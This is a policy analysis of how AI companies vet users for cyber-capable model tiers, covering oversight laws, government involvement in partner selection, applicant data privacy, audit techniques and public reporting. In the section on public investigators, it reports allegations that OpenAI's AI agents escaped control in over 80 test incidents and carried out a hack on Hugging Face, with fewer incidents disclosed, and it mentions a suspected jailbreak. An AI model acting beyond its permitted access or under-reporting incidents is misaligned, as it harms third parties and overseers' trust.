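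Two California bills would change who checks AI developers. SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. These bodies would report yearly to the attorney general and the legislature. A certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models, but could lose it along with the certificate. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct by them, but would leave any requirement for audits to other laws. Neither bill requires an examination of vetting. SB 813 seems more likely to lead to one, because a certifying body could include vetting in its standards, and the legal protection may be worth more to a company than avoiding a $1 million penalty.

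The European Union has the strongest powers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the AI Office demand information from developers and evaluate their models, using independent experts if it wishes. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, treats enabling large cyberattacks as a systemic risk, whether or not a person directs them. It lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. Vetting therefore fits the European rules better than it fits the American state laws, and if OpenAI relied on it as a safeguard, the AI Office could ask for evidence that it works.

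But the AI Office does not have to ask. Its power to evaluate also concerns models, so it would probably have to use document requests to examine customer files. Under the code, companies are supposed to give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but RUSI points out that the code does not define the term.

The White House accord, signed on 29 September 2026, is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

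The accord's wording about safeguards, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), concerns the capabilities and alignment of models. It also commits companies to ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which doesn't address who may use the models. A company could count vetting users among its safeguards, but it could also leave vetting out, as the published scopes of OpenAI's embedded evaluations do, and still meet the commitment.

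Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, but that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The companies could use those meetings to write a shared vetting standard that every later audit could use as a benchmark.

A federal law could eventually replace the state requirements. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead if the state designates it as equivalent, and one condition is that the federal law requires comparable independent audits. A federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, includes independent audits, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Unless the bill is changed to mention vetting explicitly, a federal audit could have the same gap as the Illinois one.

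### How officials became part of the gate

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners.

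The order says that nothing in this process authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital left off the list of partners could not rely on the order to challenge its exclusion. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but notes how much official machinery it creates.

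Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a binding export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. RUSI attributes the directive to national security concerns and a disagreement over a suspected jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all customers, and the shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy.

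Existing identity checks would have given Anthropic limited help in complying more selectively. To keep serving Americans, it would have needed to know the citizenship of every user, including its customers' employees. A standard US driver's licence usually doesn't show citizenship, and a company's registration number contains no information about its staff. AI companies that expect more directives like this one have a reason to record nationality during identity proofing. An auditor would then have to check whether they recorded it correctly.

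In July, reports appeared that the government was also deciding who could join the companies' programs. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, which cited two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic's Glasswing partners and OpenAI's Daybreak partners now needed government approval. The White House answered that participation was "voluntary", in effect denying that it approves releases. The disclaimer in the June order supports that denial.

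Both accounts may be accurate. A company can be legally free to refuse an official request and still find it very hard to do so, especially when the same government has just cut off two of the company's models. De Mooy thinks the labs probably calculated that resisting would do them more harm than complying. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence that officials controlled every name on the lists. There is much better evidence that the government had some part in the choice, because Anthropic itself says it reviews candidates for its top tier together with the US government. De Mooy writes that by early August roughly 100 organisations had access and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

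### What an audit of the company could not test

Suppose 100 organisations apply for a top tier. The company finds that 60 meet its written rules and passes them to government officials, who approve 40 and reject 20. An auditor with full access to the company could re-examine all 100 applications against the company's rules and confirm that the 40 got access and the 20 did not.

The auditor could not tell whether any of the 20 rejections was a false refusal, because the officials' criteria are secret. Officials might have wrongly excluded a third of the organisations that satisfied the company, or none. They might also have approved some of the 40 in breach of their own criteria. The company could pass its audit in all of these cases.

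Shared decisions also make it easier to avoid blame. A company could reject a customer for commercial reasons and say that the government had objected. Officials could make a political choice and leave the company to announce it. An auditor could catch the first, and sometimes the second, if each file included the officials' written reply and recorded who made the decision, when, and under what legal authority. If officials answered by phone and nobody wrote the answer down, the auditor would have nothing to check. Companies could start keeping these records now, without learning anything about the secret criteria.

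Someone with access to the government's files would have to examine the rest. Even with a security clearance, the company's auditor could read classified material only if the agencies agreed to share it. An agency's inspector general is more likely to get access, but the June order involves the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others, so several inspectors general might have to work together. Until they do, an audit report should state how many decisions involved officials and leave the officials' part out of its error rates, so that readers don't take a low rate as approval of the government's choices.

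### Security reasons and demands for published standards

There are good reasons to involve officials. They may know from intelligence that a plausible security firm is a front for a foreign government, which neither Persona nor Anthropic could be expected to discover. They may also be better able to judge which organisations most need early access. Under the June order, for example, the Department of Homeland Security must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Even De Mooy, a critic of the process, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies for decades.

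Officials have good reason to hide their evidence and detection methods, as companies do with their own fraud signals, but much less reason to hide their criteria. The law behind the select agent program, for example, lists the conditions that disqualify a person. De Mooy makes a similar point about export controls. For decades, the government published technical thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, and kept its assessment methods classified.

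Officials could likewise publish their criteria for trusted partners. They might require a partner to run critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software, have staff who can fix the flaws they find, and be free of control by certain governments. They could still keep secret how they learned that an applicant was a front. An auditor could then check most of each decision and would have to take only the intelligence on trust.

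The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. It also proposes that federally funded research centres serve as outside assessors of models, because the NSA's director now both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The same objection applies equally to officials who write secret criteria for selecting partners and then apply them, though outside assessment of models would not by itself correct a bad choice of partners.

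De Mooy calls the unpublished list "an industrial policy without accountability" and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to lose out. She is probably right, since a volunteer who maintains open-source software lacks the Treasury contacts that a large bank already has. She wants developers that disagree with a decision to get a written explanation with narrow redactions and an appeal to a different authority. An organisation refused access would need much the same.

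The government completed its framework for reviewing models on 1 August but showed it only to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Publication might not reveal how officials choose partners, because Stan describes the framework as covering the review of models before release. The groups would also need to ask for the selection criteria.

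### What public investigators could obtain

Authorities with legal powers could get records that a hired auditor might not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony from a company under investigation and from others who hold relevant evidence, which could include Persona and Amazon. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation reportedly concerns AI safety, but the FTC usually keeps the details of open investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers vetting. The FTC would have grounds to examine vetting, because policing deceptive claims is one of its main jobs and a company might make such a claim about how it vets users.

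California's case against OpenAI is more public. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of AI agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

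If the numbers are right, someone who relied on public disclosures would have known about only a third of the incidents. OpenAI might attribute part of the difference to how it defined an incident. Either way, an auditor reviewing the vetting should ask for the full internal log of wrongly approved and misused accounts and compare it with what the company has announced.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to secure and monitor its model tests, especially in the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit does not appear to concern vetting, and better checks on customers would not have prevented the attack because OpenAI's own agents carried it out. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to Associated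 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says it has worked openly to understand the problem and that the suit singles it out over something every major lab has encountered. No court has ruled on the claims.

The same legal approach could work against false claims about vetting. If OpenAI had told the public that every Daybreak Blue member had passed an identity check, investigators would have an obvious starting point in the faulty verification process it disclosed in August. The maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant is small, but a court could also order OpenAI to change its practices, which a hired auditor cannot do. But investigators need a definite statement to disprove, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep their claims vague, such as OpenAI's claim of "substantially" reduced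 risk.

California would also have trouble investigating the federal government's part in these decisions, because state courts generally cannot compel federal agencies to hand over records. The state might obtain OpenAI's copies of any unclassified correspondence with officials, but probably not the criteria the officials applied.

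## Protecting applicants' data during an audit

Most of the tests described so far require an outside auditor to look at applicants' files. If the auditor took copies away, thieves would have a second place to steal them from. The auditor can answer most questions about the vetting without creating this risk, but each way of doing so gives up some evidence.

### What a file contains and whom it could hurt

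A full file on an individual might contain a passport photo page, a selfie, a face template (measurements that software computes from the selfie), the applicant's employer and research plans, and logs of how they used the model. According to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, the verification data Anthropic may collect includes an image of the ID and details such as its number. An organisation's file may also hold contracts, test reports and client names.

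A thief could use the passport image and selfie to impersonate the applicant elsewhere. The victim can replace a passport but not a face.

Leaking an applicant's employer and research plans may be even more dangerous. Suppose a researcher lives under a government that jails people for exposing flaws in state systems. Her file would show what she planned to study and that she asked an American company for hacking tools. If she publishes under a pseudonym, the file would also reveal her legal name.

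A firm worries most about exposing its unpatched systems, since its application may name them and its prompts may describe their flaws. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run.

Even a list of names alone can cause harm. In *the watchers, pt. 2*, the pseudonymous security researcher vmfunc (2026) recounts what happened after they listed Persona engineers whose names appeared in the company's code. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote that the engineers were receiving violent threats and that some were interns or new graduates. The researcher took the names down.

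Song also wrote that more than 99% of the matches Persona finds on sanctions lists and lists of political figures are false. A leaked file could therefore link an innocent applicant to a sanctioned person with a similar name.

### How long the companies keep it

Persona lets each customer decide how long to keep verification data, up to a limit. In *An independent code review of Persona's data practices*, Song (2026) says that the limit for biometric data is three years and that Persona advises customers to delete data immediately after the check unless regulations require them to keep it.

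In his emails to vmfunc, Song put OpenAI's own retention limit at one year. He wrote this in February 2026, six months before OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers, so an auditor should confirm that the limit still applies. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) sets no fixed retention period for identity documents. OpenAI may keep data for as long as it has a legitimate business, safety or legal reason, and may keep data from banned accounts to prevent further abuse.

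Anthropic says that it decides how long Persona keeps applicants' data, but its help page doesn't give a period. In August the page still promised that Persona would delete the data "in line with the retention limits we've set", but by November that promise was gone. This may have been a simple edit, but it leaves applicants with even less information. The State of AI, relaying a report by CyberInsider, says that Anthropic's privacy policy has no retention periods for IDs, selfies or face templates either. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the policy's new rules on verification apply only to consumer accounts, so an auditor would need to ask separately about people who verify on behalf of organisations.

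An auditor can test a retention limit without seeing any passports. If OpenAI's limit is one year, Persona should be able to count the images it holds for OpenAI that are older than that, and the count should be zero unless OpenAI has recorded a reason for each exception. The auditor would also need to ask about backups and copies made by support staff.

### The Discord theft and the dispute over Persona

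Such copies can be stolen. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that someone had stolen data about users who had contacted its support or safety teams. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reported that ID photos of about 70,000 users may have been exposed. The stolen data also included names, usernames and email addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

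Discord blamed a breach at 5CA, its customer service supplier. BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025) reports that 5CA denied responsibility and said its systems had not been compromised. The attackers claimed to have 2.1 million IDs, which Discord dismissed as an exaggeration intended for extortion. The attackers counted images and Discord counted users, but that alone can't explain the gap, since each affected user would have had to submit 30 images.

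Whoever was at fault, the supplier had the photos because it used them to review appeals about users' ages. An auditor would hold copies of applicants' data for a similar reason, to check another organisation's decisions.

On 16 February 2026, researchers reported finding 53 megabytes of readable source code on a Persona server. Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that the code included 269 kinds of check, among them facial comparisons with watchlists. The researchers described the server as authorised for US government use.

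*Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) gives Persona's reply. The server was a test system that held no customer data and was separate from the one Persona had submitted for government security approval. The code was a more readable version of what every visitor's browser already downloads. Persona took the server down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the post, but the server had been running for 12 days and no automated scan had caught the exposure. Persona has since banned such files from all its public servers and said it was adding automatic blocks.

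Discord said it had already ended its trial of Persona, which lasted less than a month. Discord had told British users that Persona might store their data for up to seven days, while Song told Gioino that Persona deleted the data immediately after each check. Both statements can be true if seven days was only an upper limit.

Song also said that customers choose from the 269 checks and that none uses them all. He told vmfunc that the service Persona runs for OpenAI's sanctions screening compares only names, birth dates and countries with public lists, and that it stores nothing. This is more detail than OpenAI has published about its screening, but the researcher could not confirm it from outside.

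In June, Persona published a summary of a code review by the security firm Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits researchers spent three engineering weeks on the code and a live test environment, and found no evidence against Persona's claims about how it handles data. Song acknowledges that a company determined to hide something could do so outside the code, and that the reviewers saw no customers' data. They could confirm that the software enforces a three-year limit, for example, but not how many Daybreak applicants' passports Persona holds.

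No published evidence shows that the February exposure revealed anyone's ID. For someone planning an audit, the Discord theft is the more useful warning.

### What the law lets an auditor see

The GDPR can protect applicants in the EU even when the AI company and the auditor are American. Anyone handling their data needs a lawful basis. Consent is a weak basis, because applicants who must agree to an audit to get access have not agreed freely. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so the Illinois audit requirement would not qualify.

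The remaining legal basis is usually "legitimate interests". The company and the auditor must have a genuine interest in the audit, the use of data must be necessary for it, and the applicants' own interests must not outweigh that interest. The necessity test matters most in practice. If an auditor can answer a question by reading a file on the company's screen, taking a copy is hard to justify as necessary.

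Face data can have stricter protection. Under the GDPR, a photo becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify the person. An auditor may therefore be able to rely on legitimate interests to compare a selfie with a passport photo by eye, but running face-matching software again would generally require explicit consent or a specific law. The same distinction may explain why Persona's account of the code review reports both a three-year limit on biometric data and no evidence that Persona retains biometric data "as defined by GDPR". Persona might keep the photos and discard the templates that software makes from them.

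An audit involving many people's face data would probably also need a data protection impact assessment before it began. This document sets out what the auditor will do with the data, whether each step is necessary, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. If a high risk remains, the organisation responsible must consult the data protection authority before the audit starts.

Rules on cross-border data transfers can apply even when nobody copies anything. If an auditor in Chicago opens a file that a company holds in Dublin, the EU's regulators treat this as a transfer to the United States. The audit firm could join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework or sign the EU's standard contract clauses, which require an assessment of American law. Having staff in Europe read those files may be simpler.

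The GDPR also requires a company that processes data for a client to allow inspections by the client or an auditor the client appoints. Anthropic describes itself as the controller, the party that decides how Persona uses the data, so Persona could not simply turn away Anthropic's auditor where the GDPR applies. This right covers how Persona protects and deletes data, but probably not how well it detects forgeries.

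The companies' own promises may be a more immediate obstacle. Anthropic tells applicants that verification data "stays between you, Anthropic, and our fraud prevention partners" unless valid legal process requires disclosure. This wording does not cover sharing data with outside auditors for a voluntary audit. Anthropic should change it before commissioning one, and would still have to consider what it promised earlier applicants. OpenAI does not name auditors among the data recipients in its European policy, though it reserves the right to share data to protect the security of its products.

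Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of face geometry but not ordinary photographs. A company must publish a retention schedule and get written consent. It must also destroy the data once its purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first, so Persona's three-year limit is not enough by itself to show compliance. vmfunc asked whether Persona had assessed its compliance with the Act, but Song had not answered by the time the emails were published.

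The Act has no general exception for audits. A company that gave an auditor face templates without consent could owe $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, the range given in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. One violation for each of 500 Illinois applicants would cost the company between $500,000 and $2.5 million. The Act exempts disclosures required by law, and that exemption might cover an audit under the state's new AI law. But auditors can answer most questions without the templates, so leaving them out is safest.

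### Auditing without taking copies

| Method | What the auditor can still verify | What the auditor loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection on the company's premises | Everything in the file, including whether the faces look alike | Copies to re-examine later |
| Pseudonymised sample | Dates, rules applied, reviewers' reasons, repeat applications | Calls to employers or clients; proof that the person exists |
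| Redacted documents | Whatever remains visible, such as an expiry date | Signs of forgery under the redactions |
| Queries in a secure enclave | Totals and mismatches across all records | Clues nobody thought to search for; whether the records are true |
| Private matching between companies | Whether one company has approved someone whom another removed | The reason for the removal; anyone who used a different document |
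| Credentials that prove an attribute | That a trusted issuer vouches for the applicant's age or qualification | The applicant's identity, unless someone else holds it |

Inspection on the premises loses the least, so it is the best default for Daybreak Red and Anthropic's upper tiers. For Anthropic, this might mean a supervised login to Persona, which holds the images. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards from other industries, including review rooms, escorts, logs of what visitors open and temporary accounts that disable themselves. The paper discusses these for model evaluators, but they would also suit an auditor inspecting passports. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes access persistence among the main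 risks of letting evaluators in. If an auditor's login still worked after an audit of revocation, that would itself be a revocation failure.

The auditor can take away a case number, a conclusion and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. If the company later altered the file, the hash would no longer match. The company will see which files the auditor opens, so the auditor should mix suspicious cases with random ones.

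For a pseudonymised sample, the company replaces names and document numbers with codes and keeps the key that links the codes to people. Each person needs the same code throughout, or the auditor can't spot repeat applications. An ordinary hash of the passport number would be a poor code because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. The company should therefore add a secret key to the hash calculation.

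Replacing names with codes does little to protect applicants whose work is distinctive. If only one firm in Estonia tests railway signals, an auditor could identify it without seeing its name. In a 2025 case about the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised data may not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. But it held that the organisation collecting the data must still tell people who will receive it. OpenAI should therefore tell applicants that auditors may receive their data, even if it plans to share only coded files.

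Redaction works better on contracts than on passports. In its trial with Persona, Discord told users that everything on their ID except the photo and birth date would be blurred. Those two details are enough to check an age, but someone looking for a forgery needs the parts that redaction hides, such as the machine-readable strip. After receiving the redacted set, the auditor should choose some documents to see in full at the company's premises, so that the company risks discovery if it uses redaction to hide a defect.

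A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and produces evidence of which program ran. The auditor might use one to count accounts with Red access but no identity check. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Neither problem seems serious for a list of a few thousand approvals.

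Totals can still reveal information about individuals. If one query returns 12 approved researchers in a country, and a second query that excludes a particular university returns 11, the auditor knows that one of the 12 works at that university. Refusing to report on groups smaller than ten would not prevent this, because both totals are above ten. The company and the auditor should therefore agree on the whole set of queries beforehand. Published totals raise the same problem, which the next section covers.

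Private matching would let OpenAI and Anthropic find out whether someone removed by one has been approved by the other, without exchanging their lists. It could work like this:

1. Both companies convert each passport number, with its issuing country, into a large number h by the same public method.
2. OpenAI raises the h of each person it has removed to a secret power a and sends the results to Anthropic, which raises them to its own secret power b and returns them.
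3. Anthropic sends the h of each approved member raised to b, and OpenAI raises these to a.
4. OpenAI compares the two sets. The same passport gives the same result in both, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ.

The calculations use remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work backwards to a or b. If Anthropic shuffles the results before returning them, OpenAI learns only how many people match, which may be all an auditor needs.

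Matching would miss a person with a new passport or a criminal with a new front company. Either company could also misuse matching by entering people it was curious about, so the auditor should check that every entry corresponds to a real removal. Matching could also spread mistakes. OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue members in August because of its own technical issue, and a crude match would have flagged them to Anthropic as though they had done something wrong. A match should therefore lead to a review, never to automatic refusal. OpenAI's European policy already allows sharing with "industry peers" to prevent fraud, but Anthropic's promise to applicants seems to rule out such sharing.

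Digital credentials protect applicants' data the most, because the company may never receive the identity document. A government or professional body signs the credential, and the applicant uses it to prove one fact, such as being over 18 or holding a testing certificate. The auditor can check the issuer's signature. EU countries are due to offer digital wallets with some of these features around the end of 2026. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both reject mobile driver's licences, which can also reveal one attribute at a time. But a company cannot trace or sue someone whose name it doesn't know. The issuer could keep the name sealed and release it only after proven misuse, though attackers might then target the issuer's records instead.

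### Deleting the passport image after 30 days

Suppose a company approves an applicant on 1 March, deletes her passport image and selfie on 31 March, and keeps a record of the check, digitally signed by the identity-verification company Persona. The record contains the date, the document's type and country, a keyed code for the document's number, each check's result and score, the software version, the threshold and the final decision. An auditor arrives on 1 December, eight months after the images were deleted.

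| Audit question | Can the auditor still answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Did the check finish before access began? | Yes, by comparing the record with the access logs |
| Did the company approve anyone who had failed the check? | Yes |
| Did the check use the agreed software and threshold? | Yes |
| Did several applicants use the same passport? | Yes, from the keyed code |
| Was the passport genuine? | No, only whether the software accepted it |
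| Did the selfie show the passport's owner? | No, only the similarity score |
| Did the software reject a genuine, readable passport? | No |

The signature shows that the record came from Persona and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the check was right. Persona could also, in principle, sign a false record later and backdate it. Persona could prevent this by sending the auditor a hash of each day's records at the end of that day. The record is still personal data, because anyone with the key could recover the passport number by trying every possibility, so it needs its own deletion date. Deleting it a year after access ends would leave time for one annual audit.

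Deleting images sooner greatly reduces the number a company holds. If 5,000 people applied each year at an even rate, a company that kept images for three years would eventually hold 15,000 sets. With a one-year limit it would hold 5,000, and with a 30-day limit about 410.

The deletion rule needs an exception for appeals. One of the Daybreak Blue members who lost access in August reported having had it for more than a month, so under this rule the original images would probably have been deleted before the dispute began. The company should keep a refused applicant's images until the deadline to appeal has passed, and pause deletion for everyone affected as soon as it discovers a fault.

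The company could also keep a random sample of 300 sets for the yearly audit. This would raise the most it held at any time to just under 700, still far below 5,000, but the sample would be bad at finding forgeries. In the earlier identity-check example, about four of the roughly 8,570 people who passed had forged documents, so a random 300 would have about a one-in-eight chance of including even one. Submitting known forgeries, with official permission, would test the software much better.

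The auditor could instead visit every four weeks and read 23 randomly chosen files before the company deletes them. Thirteen visits would cover 299 files, enough to rule out a 1% error rate if none had an error, and nobody would have to keep an image for longer. Given this alternative, a company would struggle to show under the GDPR that it needed to retain a sample. Retaining one doesn't seem worth the risk, except perhaps for a few months after a change of vendor or software, when the company may want to run old images through a corrected check. In that case it should tell applicants, and encrypt the sample so that opening it requires both the company's key and the auditor's.

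### Government auditors and foreign applicants

Suppose CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, audits Daybreak Blue and its sample includes the file of a researcher in Brazil. CAISI may want to know only whether OpenAI followed its rules, but other parts of the government could use the names of foreign security researchers and the flaws they are studying for other purposes. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two models, and a government auditor's records could help enforce another such order.

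The researcher would have few ways to object. The US Privacy Act mainly protects American citizens and permanent residents, and gives some rights to citizens of designated countries. An applicant in the EU has somewhat more protection, because a foreign agency's demand does not by itself justify a transfer under the GDPR.

Existing promises still allow companies to give applicants' data to authorities. OpenAI reserves the right to give authorities personal data if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms. Song reports that Trail of Bits found no evidence of a law enforcement backdoor at Persona, but agencies don't need a backdoor if they can serve a valid legal demand. vmfunc asked what legal process would let police see the data of refused applicants, and the published emails contain no answer. Hurel and colleagues exclude government regulators and law enforcement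 from their framework, so it offers little guidance on a government auditor whose colleagues may want the data for themselves.

Government officials have intelligence about front companies, which is still a reason to involve them in audits, at least for the upper tiers. They already help choose members of Anthropic's top tier, so they would learn less that is new from auditing those files. The loss of privacy is greatest for individuals in the lower tiers, whose names the government may not have.

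A private firm could read the identified files of foreign applicants and give the agency only totals and coded findings. If officials wanted to compare applicants with a classified list, they could use private matching to reveal only the matches. An agency could defeat this protection by putting every known security researcher on its list, so an inspector general with the right clearance would have to check the entries.

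A written agreement should also bar the agency from passing applicants' data to intelligence, police or immigration officials, with narrow exceptions for imminent threats. But another agency or a later government might find a way around the agreement, so a researcher with real reason to fear exposure is reliably protected only if the agency never receives her name. The same applies if her own government offers to audit the program on its citizens' behalf.

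## What the public can be told

An auditor who keeps every applicant's file confidential must still tell outsiders enough to judge the vetting. How much depends on who is asking.

Before they apply, applicants need to know the rules, the usual wait and who will see their data. If the company refuses them, they also need a reason and a way to appeal. They can't see anyone else's file, so they need figures to compare their own case with. For example, a researcher who has waited three weeks can't tell whether that is normal unless the company publishes the usual wait.

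Regulators need evidence about particular cases, including the full audit report, the names of the people involved in each serious error, and the signals the company uses to detect fraud. They can receive this in confidence and act on it.

Most people will never apply for access, but they use browsers, banks and hospitals that a wrongly approved user could attack. They need to know how many people have access, how often the company has made mistakes, and whether it has fixed them. Totals can provide this information without naming anyone.

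The public also has an interest in whether the company favours some applicants over others. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that AI companies controlled which outside researchers could study their models, and so could favour research that threatened their business less. They recommended regular transparency reports. Trusted-access programs carry a similar risk, because a company could disadvantage security firms that compete with it.

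### A report for one half-year

The main figures could fit on one page. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Defensive tier | Attack-testing tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting at the start | 300 | 20 |
| New applications | 5,000 | 160 |
| Approved | 3,900 | 50 |
| Refused | 950 | 85 |
| Withdrawn | 150 | 15 |
| Waiting at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Access revoked | 210 | 4 |
| Median decision time | 2 days | 19 days |
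| Slowest tenth of decisions | Over 9 days | Over 48 days |
| Refusals appealed | 120 | 12 |
| Refusals reversed | 30 | 3 |
| False approvals found by the company | 11 | 0 |
| False approvals found by others | 3 | 1 |

Readers can use the first six rows to check that every application is accounted for. In the defensive tier, 5,300 applications were already waiting or newly arrived, and the counts for the four possible outcomes also add up to 5,300. If the table left out waiting applications, a company could keep its refusal rate low by never answering difficult applicants.

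Reporting each tier separately keeps the larger tier's results from hiding the smaller tier's. The company refused 63% of the attack-testing applications it decided, but the combined rate for both tiers is 21%, almost the same as the defensive tier's 20%. A breakdown by region can expose uneven treatment if the auditor's adjusted comparison appears beside the raw rates.

The report should give the reasons for revocations, because 210 revocations could mean that the company is good at catching misuse or that it is bad at choosing members. It should separately count revocations for lapsed security settings, job changes, suspected misuse and the company's own errors. OpenAI's removals of Daybreak Blue members in August would count as company errors.

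Reports on decision times, like those on revocation delays, need to give both a typical figure and the slowest cases, because a defender who waits seven weeks for a decision is effectively denied access for that time. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic expects Red Team reviews to take up to a few weeks and gives qualifying organisations Defense Access in the meantime. Publishing the actual times would show whether it meets that expectation.

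Appeal figures are easy to misread because many people never appeal. In the example, reviewers reversed a quarter of the refusals that defensive applicants appealed, but another 830 applicants never appealed. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that in the second half of 2024 the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4% of those appealed. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong equally often, Anthropic would have made about 46,000 mistakes in total. The true number could be much lower, because spammers probably appeal less often than people with a good case.

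The number of known false approvals depends on how hard anyone looked for them. A company that reports none may have excellent checks or may never have re-examined a file. The report should therefore state how many files the company and the auditor examined, and give the auditor's estimate of the error rate with its margin of error.

### How to report an auditor's findings

Accounting firms already have a public format for this kind of work, the SOC 3 report, which a company can post for anyone to read. It uses the same criteria as a SOC 2 report, which is restricted to readers who know the service well enough to interpret it. The SOC 3 report contains the auditor's opinion, the company's assertion and a short description of the system, but leaves out the individual tests and their results.

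Suppose an auditor finds three late revocations in a sample of 59 and still judges the controls effective overall. The SOC 2 Type 2 report would list the three failures, but the SOC 3 report would give only the favourable opinion, so its readers could not tell whether the company had fixed anything.

US inspectors general often publish more than a SOC 3 report contains. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general released two audits of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers.

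One audit examined the airport machines that compare travellers' faces with their IDs. According to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*, the machines' routine deletion of passenger data worked. But a vendor doing repairs or upgrades could copy passport and licence images without TSA knowing, and TSA could not verify that the vendor had deleted them properly. The inspector general withheld the number of passengers affected, the airports and the dates.

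The same audit included covert tests with fraudulent IDs. The test results are classified or otherwise unavailable, but the public can see how many recommendations followed and the status of each.

| Subject | Recommendations | Open, with an agreed plan | Open, with no agreed plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's access to passenger images | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Detecting fraudulent IDs | 6 | 4 | 2 |

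TSA rejected one of the six recommendations on fraudulent IDs. An AI company could also publish how many recommendations it received about a weakness in its forgery checks, and how many it rejected, without explaining how to exploit the weakness. The inspector general labels recommendations with an agreed plan "open and resolved". The company should avoid that label because many readers would think the problem had been fixed.

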